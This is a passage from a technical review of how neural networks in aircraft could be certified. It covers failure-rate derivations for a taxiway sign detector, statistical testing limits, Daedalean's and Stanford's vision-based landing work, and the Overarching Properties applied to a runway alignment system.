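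If the warning fails, the aircraft might go the wrong way along a one-way taxiway or roll onto a road. But the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, and the system only helps if they are distracted. The assessment therefore classes a lost or faulty warning as minor, with a maximum probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour.

The aircraft's speed limits how many images the network can use to detect a sign. At 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking, for a total of 66 metres. The network has to start detecting a sign at 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. That is enough time for 12 images at ten a second.

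### From flight hours to images

Pai's derivation has four steps:

1. The ceiling for a faulty warning is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could cause the hazard, divides this allowance among the causes. Missed signs get 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. With flights averaging four hours, that is a tenth of the ceiling.
3. An aircraft passes two "no entry" signs on an average flight, so the component may miss each one with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000.
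4. The component misses a sign if the network finds it in fewer than six of the 12 images. The permitted miss rate per image follows from this rule.

Fault trees normally leave out software because its errors are not random. A fixed network also always gives the same answer to the same image, but Pai includes it because the images arrive unpredictably. The network's failure probability is the total probability of the images it gets wrong.

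Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the probability of at least seven misses in 12 is:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. (The paper prints the last exponent as *n* − 1, but its results match *n* − *i*.) When *p* is 10%, the sum is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. It reaches the full allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

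EASA's objective LM-04 calls for developers to limit the error on new data but does not specify the limit. Pai's method derives the limit from the hazard. The earlier assessment allowed the network to miss 19% of images and required only five detections. By Pai's formula, such a component would miss about one sign in 2,500, twice the permitted rate.

### What the independence assumption hides

The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the confirmation rule. Requiring five detections instead of six would raise it to 17%, and requiring seven would lower it to 8%. But requiring fewer detections also makes false warnings more common. If the network detected a sign in 10% of images that contain none, then even with six detections required, about one group of 12 images in 1,850 would trigger a false warning, or one every 37 minutes of taxiing. Pai considers only situations with a sign present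 and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they cover false detections.

Exposure matters less. If an aircraft passed ten signs per flight instead of two, the target would be five times stricter, but the permitted miss rate per image would fall only from 12.4% to 9.6%.

A system with more authority would have a lower ceiling. The next table applies Pai's formula to all four ceilings, assuming missed signs get the same share of each.

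| Failure condition | Permitted misses per sign | Permitted misses per image |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.4% |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1% |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1% |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6% |

By this arithmetic, a network that misses one image in 60 would be good enough to prevent a catastrophe. That is not believable. The calculation assumes that errors on different images are independent, but consecutive images show the same sign in the same light from almost the same place.

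Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, and it misses the other signs in 9.1% of images. Its overall miss rate is 10%, as required, but it fails to report at least 1% of signs, 50 times the permitted rate.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the assumption of independence serves only to write the requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic, correlated images. This argument works for the requirement on whole signs, which engineers can test directly. The requirement on single images is no substitute, because the network in the example meets it.

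Pai also calculates how many test images engineers would need to check the miss rate per image. If ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true rates, and δ is the permitted chance of a larger one, the number is:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε at 0.012 (half the gap between 10% and 12.4%) and δ at 0.001, the test needs 26,393 independent images. Images from the same approach are not independent, so collecting that many would take about as many approaches. Testing whole approaches requires fewer of them and measures what matters for the aircraft's safety.

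### What a test without failures can show

The 3/*n* limit used for the altitude network also applies to whole signs. If the component misses each sign with probability *p*, the largest value of *p* that engineers cannot reject with 95% confidence, after *n* independent approaches without a miss, satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Engineers therefore need about 3/*p* tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most *p*.

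The same formula works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant:

| Claimed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running continuously | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

Testing the braking system to a failure rate of one in 5,000 signs requires 15,000 approaches. Each lasts 1.2 seconds, so the test would use about five hours of video. The video would be hard to collect, because at two signs per flight the approaches would take 7,500 flights. That is expensive but possible, and engineers would not have to look inside the network. If the failure condition were major, they would need 1.5 million approaches.

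A component that only just meets its target, with one miss in 5,000 approaches, has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 15,000 approaches without a miss. A component ten times better has a 74% chance. If one miss occurs, engineers need about 23,700 approaches instead of 15,000. If they retrain the network to correct the miss, they have to start the test again because the network has changed.

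Other calculations give lower failure rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common estimate that treats every failure probability as equally likely before testing. The estimate is (failures + 1) / (tests + 2), or about one in 15,000 here. This is a reasonable best guess, but the test can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates at least three times as high.

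### Conditions on the test data

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) says that data should at least be representative, relevant, complete and accurate. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. The 3/*n* formula gives the amount, but only for data that meets strict conditions.

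The test must include each kind of approach in the same proportion as in service. Suppose one approach in ten takes place at night but only one test approach in 100 does, and the component misses one sign in 200 at night and none by day. In service, it would miss one sign in 2,000, two and a half times the permitted rate. The test would include only 150 night approaches, so the component would have a 47% chance of passing.

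The approaches must also be independent. If engineers film 50 signs 300 times each, they have 15,000 approaches. But if the condition of the sign determines whether the network finds it, they have tested only 50 cases, and the limit is about 6%, not 0.02%. Real data will usually fall between these extremes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports from related work that even small departures from independence can significantly affect such claims.

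Accurate labels can be hard to obtain, and with only one miss permitted in 5,000, a few labelling errors could decide the result. If the people labelling the images overlook the same faded signs as the network, those misses will not count as failures.

Finally, the result applies to one version of the component in one environment, and a new sign design or a different camera would weaken the claim. The result also holds only if engineers did not use the test images to develop the component.

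### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If the system processes ten inputs a second, it can get at most about three in 10¹⁵ wrong. At that failure rate, testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

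They also examined the shortcut of measuring how quickly a program improves as programmers remove bugs and projecting the trend forwards. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend reached the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in a test. A sign detector looks like such a system because it processes only two signs per flight. The catastrophic row of the earlier table would require 15 billion approaches. A simulator that generated and checked 1,000 approaches a second would finish in less than six months.

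The result would apply to simulated signs, however. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), they agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and the program that checks the answers is right. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it.

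These arguments were about ordinary software, for which aviation standards rely on reviews and coverage instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that DO-178B, the earlier edition of the software standard, requires a very low failure probability but accepts evidence that cannot demonstrate it. They added that nobody had systematically measured how much good practice reduces failures. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk when they could have measured reliability.

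Scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, which supports the standards against this criticism, but its software was written by people and could be reviewed. Engineers could neither test a level A network sufficiently nor review its design, so the success of DO-178C is little reason to trust such a network.

### Where more confidence could come from

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that critical components require a near-complete understanding of their behaviour, and that this is considered infeasible for machine learning. Their 2025 paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, concludes that engineers should concentrate on using AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe.

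Mathematical proof is another option, but Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that it is practical only if designers plan for it from the start. A sign detector has no specification comparable to the collision-avoidance table.

Engineers can also add redundancy. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied driverless freight trains, which must not miss obstacles more than 10⁻⁷ times per hour. They concluded that a single network cannot achieve this. Their design has three modules, each of which combines a network with conventional image processing and reports an obstacle if either detects one. They calculated that the design meets the target if the channels fail independently, and proposed a statistical test for that independence.

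Butler and Finelli's paper gives a strong reason not to rely on such a test. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

A more promising use of redundancy relies on a guard simple enough that it may contain no faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that if the network misses a sign with probability *p*, and the guard is imperfect with probability *q*, both fail on the same sign with a probability of at most *p* × *q*. This bound allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect guard fails on every sign that the network misses.

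For example, a guard program could compare the aircraft's GPS position with a map of the airport's "no entry" signs. If tests show that the network's miss rate is at most one in 5,000, and engineers are 99% confident that the guard is perfect, the combined miss rate is at most one in 500,000, the rate permitted for a major failure condition in the table above. Demonstrating the same rate by testing the pair as a black box would take 1.5 million approaches.

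Salako and Muhammad show how much prior confidence of this kind matters by calculating the worst outcome compatible with an assessor's assumptions. Suppose a guard has handled 15,000 signs without a failure, and we want to know its chance of handling another 15,000 without one. If the assessor assumes nothing beforehand, the method guarantees no minimum. If the assessor was already 50% confident that the guard was perfect, the chance is at least 83%, and with 90% confidence it is at least 97%. Reviews and proofs can support confidence that a short program and an airport map are perfect, but nobody expects perfection from a network that reads camera images.

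## A vision-based landing system, tested from outside and examined from inside

Engineers who accept that a neural network will make mistakes still have to choose what evidence to collect about it. Two groups have studied networks that locate a runway in a camera image, which could help an aircraft land without GPS or radio beacons. The Swiss company Daedalean mainly measured its network's behavior, while researchers at Stanford University examined what their network represents internally. Romeo Valentin worked on both projects.

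Daedalean began with two joint projects with EASA. The first, in 2019 and 2020, used runway landing as its example and produced the W-shaped development process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which finished in 2021. That project used traffic detection as its example and covered flight hardware, explainability and safety assessment. Daedalean then applied the process to a working landing system in a project with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, which the FAA made public in May 2022.

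### From a picture to a position

Daedalean's system is for small aircraft landing in daylight, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway. It works in five steps:

1. A camera takes six pictures a second, and a detection network looks for runways in them.
2. Ordinary software cuts out the area around the chosen runway and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels.
3. A second network estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the picture, such as the angle between its sides. It also estimates how uncertain they are.
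4. Ordinary software combines the six numbers with the runway's true width, which it looks up in a database, to calculate the aircraft's position.
5. A filter smooths the successive positions.

The six numbers are convenient to check because they define an outline that the system can draw over the picture, and a person can see whether it fits the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the outline fits and the database is right, the position will be correct, however the network arrived at the numbers.

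They assign the system's guidance to level C if the system only advises a pilot, but to level A if it steers an autonomous aircraft, because an undetected error could then cause the aircraft to fly into the ground.

### What Daedalean measured

Daedalean developed the second network with more than 200,000 labelled photographs from 14 airports and about 30,000 synthetic images. To measure coverage, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions into 1,000 cells and found images for about 700 of them. Many of the empty cells represented approaches that would be dangerous to fly. The data also lacked desert backgrounds and included too little bad weather.

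On new landing approaches to runways in the training data, the network's errors were close to those in training. On other runways, the errors varied more and showed a consistent bias. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some features of the training runways. Collecting a separate test set would have cost too much, so these results come from images that had also guided development.

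In March 2021, a Cessna carried the system on 18 approaches in Florida, with FAA staff on board.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary approach to a familiar runway | Guidance from 1.9 nautical miles, mostly within 0.3 degrees of GPS |
| Sharp turns | The system sometimes lost the runway for a few seconds |
| Unfamiliar runway with another beside it | No guidance on two of four approaches |
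| Unfamiliar runway with the sun in view | Good guidance, but one approach slightly underestimated distance and height |
| Fading light | Guidance began later, but always more than 1 nautical mile away |
| Low light outside the system's limits | No guidance |
| Cruising between airports | The system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway |

Several of these problems began outside the networks. The system lost the runway during turns because its prototype computer could run the detection network only once every 1.4 seconds. It underestimated distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width. Contracts need to account for this second kind of fault, because the outline can fit the runway perfectly while the estimated position is wrong.

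When the parallel runway interfered with the system, it reported higher uncertainty and withheld guidance, which is a safe way to fail. The river is more worrying because the system identified it as a runway. Daedalean had not finished the system's check for unfamiliar images, so that check was off during the flights. FAA pilots also noted that in the evening they could see a runway the system had not detected.

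Flight tests on this scale can expose faults but can't show that the failure rate is low. Even 18 approaches without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails on less than about 15% of approaches.

Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* reports that the avionics company Avidyne applied in December 2021 for level C approval of a traffic detector that uses Daedalean's software. Daedalean and the manufacturer Moog later tested navigation, traffic detection and landing guidance on a helicopter, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025).

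### What a generalisation bound promises

Balduzzi and colleagues also worked through an example of a generalisation bound, the limit on errors with new data that EASA's objective LM-04 asks for. Let *m* be the average error on *n* test images, μ the average over all the images the aircraft could meet, and σ the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then with probability 1 − δ:

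|μ − *m*| ≤ √2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √*n*

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. Balduzzi and colleagues divide each error by the uncertainty that the network reports, so an error of 1 is as large as the network would typically expect. They assume that σ is below 5 and set δ at about one in 100 million, which makes erf⁻¹(1 − δ) about 4.05. With a million test images, the limit is:

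√2 × 5 × 4.05 / 1,000 ≈ 0.029

One of the six numbers had a measured average error of 0.284, so its true average would be between 0.255 and 0.313.

Daedalean's validation sets held about 12,000 images in total. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed for the sake of the example that a much larger set would give the same averages. They estimate that collecting a million test images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that labelling them would then take 20 people about six weeks.

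Errors in consecutive images are also correlated. In the training approaches, the correlation lasted about three seconds, or 18 images, so a million images in sequence would provide only about as much evidence as 56,000 independent ones. The next table shows the effect on the limit.

| Test images | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 million, independent | 0.029 |
| 1 million, correlated over 18 images | 0.12 |
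| 12,000, independent | 0.26 |

Balduzzi and colleagues disclose that they left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there had a clear bias, probably from a lack of training data. But a bound should account for this kind of failure. The calculation illustrates the method and is not evidence that the system is safe.

The bound also concerns averages, which can hide rare, large errors. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the real errors departed from the normal distribution mainly at the extremes, so estimates based on it of how rare such errors are may be wrong.

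### Why bounds for large networks are loose

A bound based on test images treats the network as a black box. Other bounds need only the training images, but they have to allow for the possibility that training picked a network that fits those images by luck. The more networks training could have picked, the greater this risk. In a simple version for error rates, if there are *M* possible networks, then with probability 1 − δ the error rate on new images exceeds the rate in training by at most:

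√((ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*))

Daedalean's second network is actually a group of four, each with about 2.25 million weights. If each weight takes up 32 bits, one of these networks has 72 million bits, so *M* is 2 to the power of 72 million and ln *M* is about 50 million. With 200,000 training images, the formula gives:

√(50,000,000 / 400,000) ≈ 11.2

The bound therefore limits the rise in the error rate to 1,120 percentage points. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, every network meets this limit, and the bound gives no information about this one. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Reducing the bound to 10 percentage points would take about 2.5 billion images.

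Better methods rely on the fact that engineers can often compress a trained network greatly without changing its behaviour much, which makes the effective number of possible networks far smaller. The resulting bounds are informative but weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2019 result for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% when the measured accuracy was 65%. As of 2021, they recommended getting performance figures from test images and using the other bounds to help check whether a network is too complex for its data.

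### Recognising unfamiliar images

All these bounds assume that the images in service come from the same distribution as those used in the calculation. Daedalean's system therefore needs to recognise images that don't. Ordinary software can check properties such as brightness and contrast. Another check uses the four networks, which have the same design but started training from different random weights. If their outputs disagree or show high uncertainty, the system rejects the image.

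Balduzzi and colleagues tested the second check on runway images and on false detections from earlier flights. At their chosen threshold, it accepted 96.4% of the runway images, and 98.6% of the images it accepted showed a runway. (They swap the definitions of these two measures, but the figures fit only this reading, because loosening the threshold raises the first and lowers the second.) The runways it rejected were very distant, very close or hard to see.

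This is good evidence that the check can detect a picture with no runway, but it doesn't show whether the check would reject a picture of a runway whose shape the network gets wrong.

### Turning a picture into atoms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers also need evidence about how the network gets its answers. They accept that a full account of a deep network's mechanism "currently remains out of reach". They instead require that the network represent the runway separately from the incidental look of the picture, and that its output depend mainly on the runway. Both conditions are necessary, but a network that meets them could still be unsafe.

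The landing system uses a vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture in patches, trained to find a runway's four corners. The images came from the X-Plane flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps.

The network divides each picture into 256 patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of 384 numbers. For each runway corner, a small output layer gives every patch a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The estimated corner is the weighted average of the patches' positions. For example, if two neighbouring patches had weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the corner would be a quarter of the way from the first to the second. The output layer has only about 1,500 parameters, so the vectors must already contain the results of most of the computation needed to find the runway.

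A single number in a vector usually has no clear meaning. Valentin and colleagues assume that each recognisable feature corresponds to a direction instead, and that each vector is approximately a sum of a few directions:

*z* ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*₅₁₂*d*₅₁₂

Here *z* is the vector for a patch, each *d* is a direction, called an atom, and each *x* measures how strongly that atom is present. At most eight of the 512 values of *x* can be nonzero. The K-SVD algorithm finds the atoms by repeatedly choosing the few that best reproduce each vector, then adjusting the atoms to reduce the remaining error.

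Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and one atom, (1, 0), stood for a runway edge and another, (0.6, 0.8), for haze. A patch with the vector (2.6, 0.8) would contain the edge atom at strength 2 and the haze atom at strength 1. The atoms in the study reproduced more than 90% of the variation in a sample of the vectors, but the remainder can still affect the output.

### Content and style

Valentin and colleagues then sorted the atoms without using the network's accuracy. All four image sources show runway approaches, but they differ in appearance. An atom that responds to runway markings should be about equally common in all four, while one that responds to a simulator's artificial grass should appear mainly in one.

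For each atom, they calculated the share of patches in which it was active in each source. They then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. Two invented atoms show how this works:

| | X-Plane | Google Earth Studio | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom A | 10% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Atom B | 37% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.56 |

They labelled the half of the atoms with the lowest variation "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". The patches where selected contentful atoms were strongest showed runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while those for selected stylistic atoms showed textures and rendering faults.

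They measured how much the output depends on an atom by multiplying the atom's effect on the output layer's scores by its average strength. In the two-number example, suppose the output layer multiplies the two numbers by 1 and −0.5 and adds the results. One unit of the edge atom then raises the score by 1, and one unit of the haze atom raises it by 0.2. If their average strengths are 2 and 1, their contributions are 2 and 0.2, so the edge atom accounts for 91% of the dependence.

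For the real network, 82% of the dependence was on contentful atoms, averaged over five training runs. This is encouraging, but the measure can count an atom as important even when it has no effect on the estimated corner. For example, an atom that was equally strong in every patch would raise all the scores by the same amount and leave the estimated corner where it was. Removing atoms one at a time and watching the output would be a better test, and Valentin and colleagues plan to do this.

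The measure also didn't distinguish a better network from a worse one. The main network had already learned from a large collection of general photographs, and its average error on the test images was 4.4 pixels. A version that started from random weights had an average error of 7.4 pixels, but its dependence on contentful atoms was 80%, statistically indistinguishable from the main network's 82%. Even the better network isn't accurate enough to rely on. Its median error was 1.9 pixels, and Valentin and colleagues say errors above two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

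### A check built on 34 atoms

The atoms can also support a runtime monitor. For each picture, Valentin and colleagues average the patch vectors, giving most weight to the patches that determine the corners, and find which atoms are active in the result. A simple formula then estimates the probability that the network has found what it needs:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + sum of the weights of the active atoms))

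The starting value *b* can't be positive and the weights can't be negative, so the monitor treats a picture as untrustworthy until it finds enough useful atoms. If *b* were −3 and two atoms had weights of 2 and 2.5, *P* would be 5% with neither active, 27% with only the first and 82% with both.

The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which reduces most of them to zero. At the setting that Valentin and colleagues highlight, about 34 of the 512 atoms remained, and 78% of these were contentful, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.96, so given one random picture with a runway and one without, it would score the first higher 96% of the time.

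Valentin and colleagues made the pictures without a runway by cropping the original images so that all four corners of the runway were outside the frame. They designed the monitor for a subtler problem, in which a picture looks normal and the network gives a confident answer without having found the runway's features. The test shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, which Daedalean's check could also do without anyone interpreting the network.

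The stylistic atoms, about seven of the 34, are also a concern. Because no weight can be negative, each can only make the monitor more likely to accept a picture, so a familiar texture could make it more likely to accept a bad estimate.

Valentin and colleagues present the monitor as a response to EASA's objectives on a system's "situation representation". EASA labels those objectives as human factors, so it may have been thinking of cooperation with pilots rather than a network's activations.

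### What test data cannot separate

The main argument for looking inside a network is that two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose one network finds a runway by its painted edges and another by the dark tyre marks where aircraft touch down. If every runway in the test set has tyre marks, both could pass a million tests, and any generalisation bound based on those tests would be the same for both. But only the first would work on a newly resurfaced runway, which has no tyre marks yet, and more test images of the same kind would not reveal this.

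Researchers call this a shortcut, and it occurs in practice. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often performed worse on images from other hospitals. Networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, which was useful for predicting pneumonia because the disease was much more common at some hospitals than at others.

However, Zech and colleagues discovered the problem by testing on data from elsewhere. Daedalean tested its network on unfamiliar runways and found that it had memorised features of the familiar ones. Tests can reveal a shortcut if they include conditions in which it fails, so the disagreement is about shortcuts that nobody thought to test for.

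In principle, an internal account could reveal those too, but the sorting method that Valentin and colleagues use misses much the same things as a test set. It detects features that differ between the four image sources, so if tyre marks are equally common in all four, it will label them contentful. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of clear skies in every source.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue more broadly that certification should move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare explanation to a structural inspection, which examines why a structure holds up as well as whether it has held up so far. They want engineers to check explanations against known physics and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the network is uncertain. They think this matters most for rare events, which test data seldom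 includes, and for establishing what went wrong after an accident.

### Whether an explanation can be trusted

An explanation can be convincing but wrong. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones and found that some popular heat-map methods still produced very similar maps. Those maps could not have been showing what the networks had learned. Vinuesa and colleagues accept that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and say researchers must test whether those explanations reflect real causes.

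The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the objection further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argued that an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched perfectly, people could use it and discard the black box. She recommended building models that people can understand from the start, and disputed the common belief that these must be less accurate.

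Daedalean's design is partly interpretable, since the network's six outputs have clear geometric meanings and ordinary software does the rest. But Daedalean used a network for the hard part, getting from pixels to those six numbers, because it considered hand-written methods far less accurate. Rudin's argument is strongest for data such as medical records, where each input already has a meaning, and weaker for raw images, although she and others have worked on interpretable image classifiers.

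The philosopher Alex John London, by contrast, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) for requiring careful evidence that a system is accurate for a clearly defined use, rather than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding its effects. Plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. Daedalean takes a similar view of aviation. Future Transport News' *Explainable AI* (2022) presents the company's case that explainable AI will not make DO-178C applicable to neural networks, and that developers should demonstrate generalisation instead.

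London's argument works well when testing can show that a system meets the required failure rate, as it might for one that only advises a pilot. It works less well for an autonomous landing system at level A, where the tests would take far too long. Today's explanations aren't sufficient either. Nobody knows how to convert 82% dependence on contentful atoms into a failure rate, and the comparison between the two Stanford networks suggests that the figure is a poor guide even to ordinary accuracy.

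Explanations can still help engineers decide what to test. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred different parts of their images and measured how far the estimated position moved. Blurring the runway usually caused much larger errors than blurring the background, which suggests that the network was using the right part of the picture. One landing approach included an eight-second stretch that they thought needed further examination. If a method like this, or an analysis of atoms, suggested that a network relied on tyre marks, engineers could photograph runways without them and measure the effect. A false lead would only mean taking some unnecessary photographs, but if the method missed a shortcut, the engineers would be no better protected than before.

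## Certifying by overarching properties: a runway alignment system

A network that controls an aircraft without a pilot needs level A assurance, for which DO-178C prescribes steps that developers cannot carry out for any network. The Overarching Properties are an alternative that prescribes no development steps. They are three statements about a finished product, and if all three are true, an authority should be able to approve the product. The applicant chooses how to show that they are true and presents the reasons as an explicit argument.

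### Three properties of a finished product

The idea came from an FAA-sponsored workshop in December 2015. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) gives the wording that a working group settled on in April 2019. The last column of this table adds the nearest activity in ordinary development.

| Property | Statement | Nearest ordinary activity |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The product's "defined intended behavior" is "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior" | Reviewing the requirements |
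| Correctness | Under "foreseeable operating conditions", the implementation "is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" | Tracing and testing the requirements |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation "not required by the defined intended behavior" has "no unacceptable impact" | Structural coverage analysis |

The desired behaviour is what the stakeholders need, including anything required by regulations or the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the record of those needs, usually a set of requirements. Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions. An impact is unacceptable if it "compromises the safety assessment".

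The correctness statement mentions only the requirements and the finished product, not any tier in between, so a network's lack of low-level requirements is no obstacle in principle. However, Holloway also writes that nobody has a trustworthy way to compare a product directly with its top-level requirements, except in unrealistically simple cases. Developers of ordinary software avoid this problem by checking one tier against the next, but developers of a network have to make the direct comparison.

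Innocuity directly addresses the harm that unrequired code could cause, which structural coverage analysis addresses indirectly by looking for code that no requirement explains. Suppose programmers build an altitude display from an existing library that can also convert feet to metres, which nothing requires. Coverage analysis would show that the tests never ran the conversion, and the developers would have to account for it. But whether tests run a piece of code doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Under innocuity, the developers may keep the conversion if they can show that it doesn't compromise the safety assessment. Holloway explains that the working group wanted to allow this kind of reuse and to make sure that safety specialists examine derived requirements.

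Innocuity is therefore only as reliable as the safety assessment. The properties require a record of that assessment but don't cover how engineers carry it out.

Nobody has proved that the three properties are sufficient. Since 2016, supporters have challenged sceptics to describe a product that has all three and still doesn't deserve approval. Holloway reports that nobody had done so by 2019, which he considers suggestive but not conclusive.

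### A system that steers after touchdown

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, applied the properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after landing. The FAA sponsored the work, which engineers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova carried out, but the report is not FAA policy. The system works as follows:

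1. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, photograph the runway. Each camera feeds its own perception unit.
2. An input filter in each unit rejects images unlike the training data. For the remaining images, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error.
3. The flight management system compares the estimates from the three units and decides how to correct the aircraft's course.
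4. The autopilot steers.

In one version a pilot can override the system, and in the other nobody can. Paul and colleagues judged that a failure could be catastrophic in either version, so they assumed level A.

They used an existing network design with only about 2,300 weights. Like the small taxiing network that Katz and colleagues verified with an image generator, it takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. The images came from a flight simulator and show a single runway. The next table gives the average squared error on test images for two versions of the network, one trained on all lighting conditions and the other only on afternoon images.

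| Test images | Trained on all conditions | Trained on afternoon images |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Morning | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Night | 15.7 | 68.9 |

The figures combine the errors in distance and heading, so they don't show how far from the centreline an aircraft might stray. Even the better network has four to six times as much squared error at night as in the other conditions, and all three units would have to work in the dark at the same time. The simulated camera was also on the right wing, and Paul and colleagues describe no data for the other two positions.

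### From failure conditions to requirements

The safety assessment starts with the whole system and works down to a single network. It covers two ways of failing at each level:

| | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Steering stops | Steering is incorrect |
| Three perception units together | No estimates | Dangerously misleading estimates |
| One network | The filter rejects images that have changed, for example after a camera recalibration | Noise, tilt or stretching that was missing from the training data misleads the network |

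Paul and colleagues rated all six conditions catastrophic and say the list is not exhaustive. They count any network behaviour that could cause a higher-level failure as a failure condition, even if that behaviour is acceptable for a network. For example, no network is right about every new image, so an occasional wrong estimate is acceptable, but it can still steer the aircraft off the runway.

They then wrote four requirements:

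- The perception unit must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline.
- The network must do the same when it receives a filtered image.
- The training data must include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output.
- The flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

### The arguments for intent and correctness

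Each argument consists of a claim and its supporting premises. In outline, the premises for intent are that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, that the training data suits the foreseeable conditions and contains no incorrect or malicious samples, and that the system will not use the network outside its intended scope.

The example requirements would fail this test. They cover the angle but not the distance from the centreline, so an aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline but 10 metres to one side would meet them. Paul and colleagues wrote the requirements as illustrations, and a real project would presumably correct the omission. A reviewer can find a mistake like this without knowing anything about the network.

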